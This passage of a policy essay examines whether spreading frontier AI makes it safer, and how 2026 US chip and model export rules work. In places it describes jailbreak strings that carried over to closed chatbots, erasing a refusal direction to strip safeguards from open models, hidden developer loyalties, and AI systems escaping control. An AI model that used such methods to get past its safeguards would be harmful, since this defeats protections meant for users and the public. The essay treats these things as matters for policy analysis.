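The benefit of extra holders shrinks quickly, however. Suppose a developer hides a loyalty in its system, and each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of exposing it. Two rivals would give a 75 percent chance of discovery, and four would give 94 percent. With five firms near the frontier, each has four rivals, so nine more firms could add at most six percentage points. Over the same range, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful model keeps growing, as the calculations on the unilateralist's curse showed. This argument is therefore a strong reason to avoid going from five developers to one, but only a weak reason to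 expand to fifty.

One objection is that all five firms are American, so a US government bent on abusing power might coerce all of them. Capable developers in other democracies would be a better check on that government than a sixth American firm. New actors also have to be independent of those in power in their own countries. Selling chips to G42, a UAE company run by the ruler's brother, gives people outside the UAE an alternative to American systems but strengthens the ruling family at home. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects a more balanced world market to reduce dependence on a few countries and firms but to bring more instability and exposure to bad actors.

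Decentralized training is the most radical form of this idea. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, community-owned models might keep individuals and smaller nations from losing economic and political power. But it may be impossible to shut such a model down, because nobody would control all the machines it runs on.

The argument about power also requires a shorter lead time than Toner's. Defenders against terrorism want a long gap between the frontier and what the public can download, but a parliament, court or rival firm that checks a developer's power needs access almost as soon as the developer has it. Giving selected outsiders early access could serve both purposes. Glasswing shows that a company can do this for about 200 organizations, but Anthropic chose them itself, and deciding who gets access is also a form of power.

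### Whether more holders deter one another

Kenneth Waltz gave the classic argument for wider possession of a dangerous technology in a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better". He argued that nuclear war is so destructive that even reckless leaders avoid provoking an opponent who could strike back, and that a few weapons able to survive a first attack are enough to deter others. He thought a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than none, and better than a rapid one because governments need time to get used to them.

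Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a 1995 book, replied that the military organizations that handle the weapons have narrow interests and make mistakes. He thought deterrence was stable only if no rival attacked a country while it was building its first weapons, the weapons could survive an attack, and nobody used them by accident or without permission. Sagan had studied near misses, including one during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun.

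Waltz and Sagan both found new evidence in India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later. Waltz argued that the war stayed small because both sides had the bomb, while Sagan argued that Pakistan's army started it partly because the bomb made the army feel safe. No two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war, which favors Waltz, but there are few such pairs, and Sagan argued that a single failure could outweigh decades of peace.

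The case is much weaker for AI because attackers can often hide. Suppose an attack is worth G to the attacker, and the victim identifies and punishes the attacker with probability a at a cost to it of C. The threat works only if

a × C > G

A nuclear missile can be traced to its source, so the chance of identifying the attacker is close to 1, and the punishment only has to exceed the gain to deter an attack. If the chance is 5 percent, as it might be for a well-hidden cyberattack, the punishment has to be 20 times as large as the gain. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and Russian hacking continued.

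Small groups are harder still to deter, since they may have no territory to lose and some of their members may want to die. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that they are also harder to detect if they run a model on their own computers. States may have more success against such groups by working together. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their two governments could cooperate against them. That cooperation would rest on a shared interest and would not require more states to have the most dangerous systems.

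Deterrence would do almost nothing to stop an AI system that has escaped control, because nobody may know where its copies are, and a threat works only on something that values what it would lose. Governments could instead threaten the developer before a system escapes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which each power doesn't try to dominate AI because its rivals would sabotage its data centers. This might restrain a few states with enormous, visible projects, but every additional project would make monitoring harder. The policy also relies on preventive attack, which Sagan listed among the ways deterrence fails.

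Deterrence therefore covers, at most, large, deliberate attacks by states that others can identify. By Waltz's own account, it also requires capabilities to spread slowly, over years and decades, but open models follow the frontier within months.

### More researchers looking for faults

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it without its developer's permission, which has produced useful warnings. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on several closed systems, including ChatGPT. The companies running those systems had not found this weakness, and they could respond because they still controlled their models.

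For open models, the same kind of research can help attackers as much as developers. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open chat models represented the decision to refuse a request as a single direction in their internal activity. Erasing that direction made the models stop refusing. Developers learned from this that their safeguards were shallow, but everyone also gained an easy way to remove those safeguards from a downloaded copy.

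Glasswing is also a reason not to rely on many people reading code to find its flaws. Programmers around the world could read the code of wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Since then, the shortage has been of people to check and repair the flaws AI finds.

Study by outside researchers helps most against accidents, hidden biases and secret loyalties, and it may help people learn to control AI systems. It helps much less against malicious users, who benefit from the same discoveries. For the study to be useful before release, researchers need time to examine the model and the developer needs time to fix what they find, probably at least several weeks. Publishing the weights first leaves no time for this. Much of the research can also be done on small or older models,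 so the world already has many of its benefits, and each stronger release adds fewer new ones. Faults that appear only in the most capable systems are an exception, and researchers can study them only if the developer gives them access.

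## Can exports spread the use of AI without spreading dangerous capabilities?

Exports can spread the use of AI without spreading dangerous capabilities when the seller keeps control of the product after the sale. An American company that runs a model on its own servers can let foreign customers use it and still refuse requests or close accounts. Chips and model weights, however, give the buyer abilities that the seller cannot easily take back. In 2026, American export conditions worked best where the exporter could still cut off supply, and they did little about chips and weights that had already been delivered.

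### What each kind of export hands over

| Export | What the buyer controls | What the buyer can do alone | What the seller can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | An account | Save the answers and distill them | Refuse requests, close the account |
| American-run data center in the buyer's country | Land, power supply and permits | Put pressure on the operator or seize the site | Choose customers, withhold new chips |
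| Chips sold outright | The chips | Run, fine-tune or train models | Withhold new chips and support |
| Open weights | A permanent copy | Run and fine-tune the model, and remove its safeguards | Nothing |

A package that combines these forms is as hard to control as its least controlled part. For example, a ministry that buys a monitored health service together with an open model also gets the model's weights, which it can run without monitoring.

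The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the American AI Exports Program to count cloud services run by American companies as exports. If a foreign government objects to depending on those companies, IFP would offer data centers inside the country and confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. The American operator then can't read a foreign hospital's records, for example. The same method can help protect a developer's model weights from the host government's engineers.

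Confidential computing also makes it harder for the operator to see what a customer is doing. But the operator still knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Without reading anyone's data, a government could therefore cap local training in data centers that American companies run. If the buyer owns the chips, the exporter has to rely on the buyer's records or send inspectors.

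### The June order on Claude

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a license to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States, or to foreign nationals inside it. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that another company claimed to have found a way around the safeguards on Mythos. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which an Amazon researcher found the weakness in Fable 5 and Amazon's chief executive passed it on. Officials feared that attackers could use the weakness to break into computers. Anthropic answered that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months.

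Anthropic cut off both models for all its customers that night, including Americans. The order applied to a French engineer on a temporary visa in California as well as to a company in Paris. A developer that doesn't know its customers' citizenship cannot block only the foreign ones. The official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let selected trusted companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. The government restored access to the models 18 days after the order, according to Lawfare.

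Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but a Fable customer sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, took the view that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

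The government could reply that customers can extract part of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to an engineer slowly reconstructing ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs. Giving a foreigner that version is not a deemed export under the export rules, so the possibility of slow extraction is a poor argument for controlling a model's answers. On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

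The episode shows the safety advantage of serving a model instead of publishing its weights. After one letter, every customer lost a capability within hours. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the letter could not have affected downloaded copies. Export rules are also less strict for open models, because they generally exempt software that is already widely available. The strictest action of the year therefore applied to a model whose developer could already monitor its users.

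The order also gave foreign buyers a reason to prefer models whose weights they can keep. A ministry that had built a service on Fable would have lost access without warning, even if it had done nothing wrong. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the following month, and the US government cannot switch that model off. An order limited to hacking requests or to named customers would have damaged trust less, though officials who believed an attack was close may have thought they had no time to design one.

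### The November rule on rented chips

The June order tried to treat the use of a model as an export, which raised a legal problem. Since 2009 BIS had held that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips avoids this problem by attaching the condition to the chips themselves.

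The department released the 132-page rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement can also apply after the sale if the chips' owner switches to serving such customers, even if that owner took no part in the original export.

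"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest score. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a GB300, the chip the Gulf states are buying, about 60,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. At a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than twelve years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about seven and a half months to perform 5 × 10^24, roughly what Epoch AI thinks it took to train Kimi K2.5. The same chips could run about 20 copies of Kimi K3.

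The limit applies to one data center or to several that are linked to share work. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected centers would have 7,000 in total and stay under the limit at each center. Using the chips together for one large training run would probably make the centers "linked", but using them separately for the practice tasks in reinforcement learning might not.

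Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop serving them. This is a change from May, when BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using the chips they had. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined "bona fide." Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Lutnick judged to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters report on the shipments. Amazon can therefore keep equipping its sites in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for a license. The department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or trade blacklists, according to Stan (2026),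 in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

### What the November rule leaves open

The rule governs chips that leave the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still build data centers on American soil and use them from abroad. Chinese companies can also train models at home on chips they already have. Nanos, Patel and Sherman's firm, SemiAnalysis, thinks Chinese developers may now do this and use foreign data centers to run finished models.

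Direct sales to China are another gap, because exporters can still apply to sell H200s there under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The license conditions include third-party testing, a 50 percent cap on sales and a ban on military use. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubts that BIS could verify how a Chinese buyer uses the chips, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

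The November rule also sorts customers by nationality, regardless of what they train. A developer in Brazil or the UAE that has the chips may train a model with dangerous capabilities and publish the weights. The Biden administration had at least tried to cover finished closed models in its rule. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers in some cases had to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training. The November rule deleted the export category for model weights, so officials who want to stop a transfer may now have to write to a single company, as Lutnick did in June.

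Neither of this year's actions prevents Z.ai or an American company from publishing a model's weights, although a shortage of rented chips may delay Z.ai's next model.

### Security terms in the Exports Program

On the day that the Commerce Department released the chip rule, it named the 33 consortia in the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required applicants to describe how they would secure their software and AI systems, which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones suited to the market, those measures would meet, and how they would comply with export controls. Applicants did not have to name a buyer.

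The rescinded 2025 rule was more specific than the Exports Program. According to a BIS question-and-answer page, it expected approved data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest American government standard for cloud services handling unclassified data, and to screen their staff, owners and suppliers. The Exports Program instead considers whether a proposal is consistent with American standards such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that lets each organization choose its own level of protection.

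Many of the other rules concern ownership. A consortium may not include members, subcontractors or local partners from a "country of concern", such as China, and may not offer open models developed there. Other open models qualify if an American company deploys, fine-tunes and supports them. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the hardware or the AI model for a package in its own country. Applicants may also offer to train local workers.

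These terms would help keep intruders and Chinese suppliers out of a foreign ministry's systems, but they do little to limit what the ministry does with those systems. A proposal need not include a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, or any limit on local training. The program leaves those questions to export licensing. Selection does not guarantee a license, but it can bring a faster review, so the program puts pressure on the one step where officials could set such limits.

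Sam Winter-Levy, who described the three export strategies in 2024, criticized the program's purpose before the government chose any participants. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the program for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If the companies would have made the same sales without help, the government has given them diplomatic support without getting security commitments in return.

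The program's design partly bears them out. The department promised to accept every proposal that it found to be in the national interest, with no limit on the number and no fixed scoring. But its call for proposals gives more weight to markets where American help could sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology. The department also selected 33 consortia after receiving 78 applications, so it did not accept everyone. None of this shows that officials asked for anything in return.

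Adoption-first advocates have the opposite worry. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2025) asked the Commerce Department to make clear that the program exists to expand American exports, not to act as a gatekeeper.

### Checks on size, place and customer

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft BIS rule that would have made conditions stricter as purchases grew. The draft counted GB300 chips or their equivalent. The last column of the table shows how long the chips at each boundary would take to perform 10^26 operations at a third of peak speed.

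| Purchase | Conditions in the draft | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Exemption, probably with customer checks | Nearly 4 years with 1,000 chips |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Advance approval, disclosure of the project's purpose and customers, possible inspections | From nearly 4 years down to a week |
| Over 200,000 | Security guarantees from the host government and investment in American AI | A week or less |

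This approach places few requirements on a hospital or university and many on a buyer that could train a frontier model. The middle group of buyers is too broad, since one with 35,000 chips could train such a model in about 40 days, but officials could have set stricter terms within that group.

The draft failed for political reasons. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect the president's position, and the government withdrew it on March 13. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at IFP, agreed that the draft could limit the spread of the technology, but he thought its global reach was too broad and suspected that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies. According to Fudan University's account, inspections would turn data centers in Europe into American enclaves. A Chinese university has reason to stress that complaint, but governments that want control over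 their own AI are likely to share it.

Checking where chips are is less intrusive than inspecting a building. Two bills introduced in Congress in May 2025, both called the Chip Security Act, would require export-controlled chips to include a way of verifying their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometers of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

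Such a check would have made much of the smuggling described earlier easier to catch. It would not stop a customer in Beijing from renting a chip in Malaysia, since the chip's reported location would be correct.

Customer checks are meant to close that gap. Under the November rule, data centers and exporters are expected to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. According to Fudan, existing guidance also has exporters ask for proof that a buyer was in business before October 2022, which makes it harder to use a new shell company. These checks depend on how hard the seller looks, because the license requirement applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and a cloud company loses revenue when it finds a problem. The checks also identify the customer but not what the customer is training, so they are useful against Chinese companies, which the rules define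 by ownership, and much less useful against a criminal group operating through a company that looks legitimate.

### Bargains with single countries

Governments negotiate some export conditions with each other. The UAE's deal combined security terms with a promise to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over a decade. The security terms may reduce the risk of technology leaking to China. The investment does not improve safety, and a government that uses its bargaining power to secure investment has less left to demand inspections or limits on training.

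Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the country tiers in the Biden rule, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and making separate deals with countries that lean toward neither Washington nor Beijing. Tiers give buyers a standard they can plan for. Separate deals can fit a country's circumstances, but the next buyer will ask for the most lenient terms any other country has received. The UAE's government agencies no longer need licenses, for example, so Saudi Arabia can ask for the same exemption.

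### What conditions cost, and whether they hold

The costs of the November rule appeared quickly. Customers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after it, by SemiAnalysis's count, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks froze loans for related projects. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the restrictions to reduce demand for AI computing across the region.

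The rule targeted Chinese customers, so much of that lost business was intended. The harm to adoption is the part that falls on Malaysian or Brazilian firms with no Chinese customers, and nobody has separated it from the intended losses.

Strict export terms also risk losing buyers to rival suppliers. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages from Alibaba and Huawei, which combine Chinese chips, cloud services and trained models for buyers with little technical experience. A ministry that needs 50 chips to run a tax service could easily choose one of these over an American offer that comes with inspectors. No Chinese company can yet offer 100,000 chips for a training cluster. Strict terms would therefore lose the most sales and add the least safety on small purchases. They would lose few sales on the largest clusters, as the Gulf states'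 acceptance of American terms suggests.

Earlier export conditions worked poorly. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China despite the license requirements. Part of their evidence is public trade data. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China, because China counts where a server was made and Taiwan counts where it went first. These figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which fits AI servers far better than ordinary ones. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data and relied partly on private sources.

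The newer rule has one advantage over promises from buyers because it gives the companies with the most to lose a reason to refuse a sale. Pressure may also lead to enforcement by host countries. On November 12, as the rule approached, Malaysia announced that it was considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of advanced chips.

These conditions may not last. Lawfare argues that controls now cost American chip companies billions of dollars in sales, so governments keep switching between strict and lax rules, and China has used the lax periods to stockpile equipment legally. Even the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Exports Program, has called for "rigorous and consistent security rules". The November rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and data center operators have already begun deciding which of its limits to contest.
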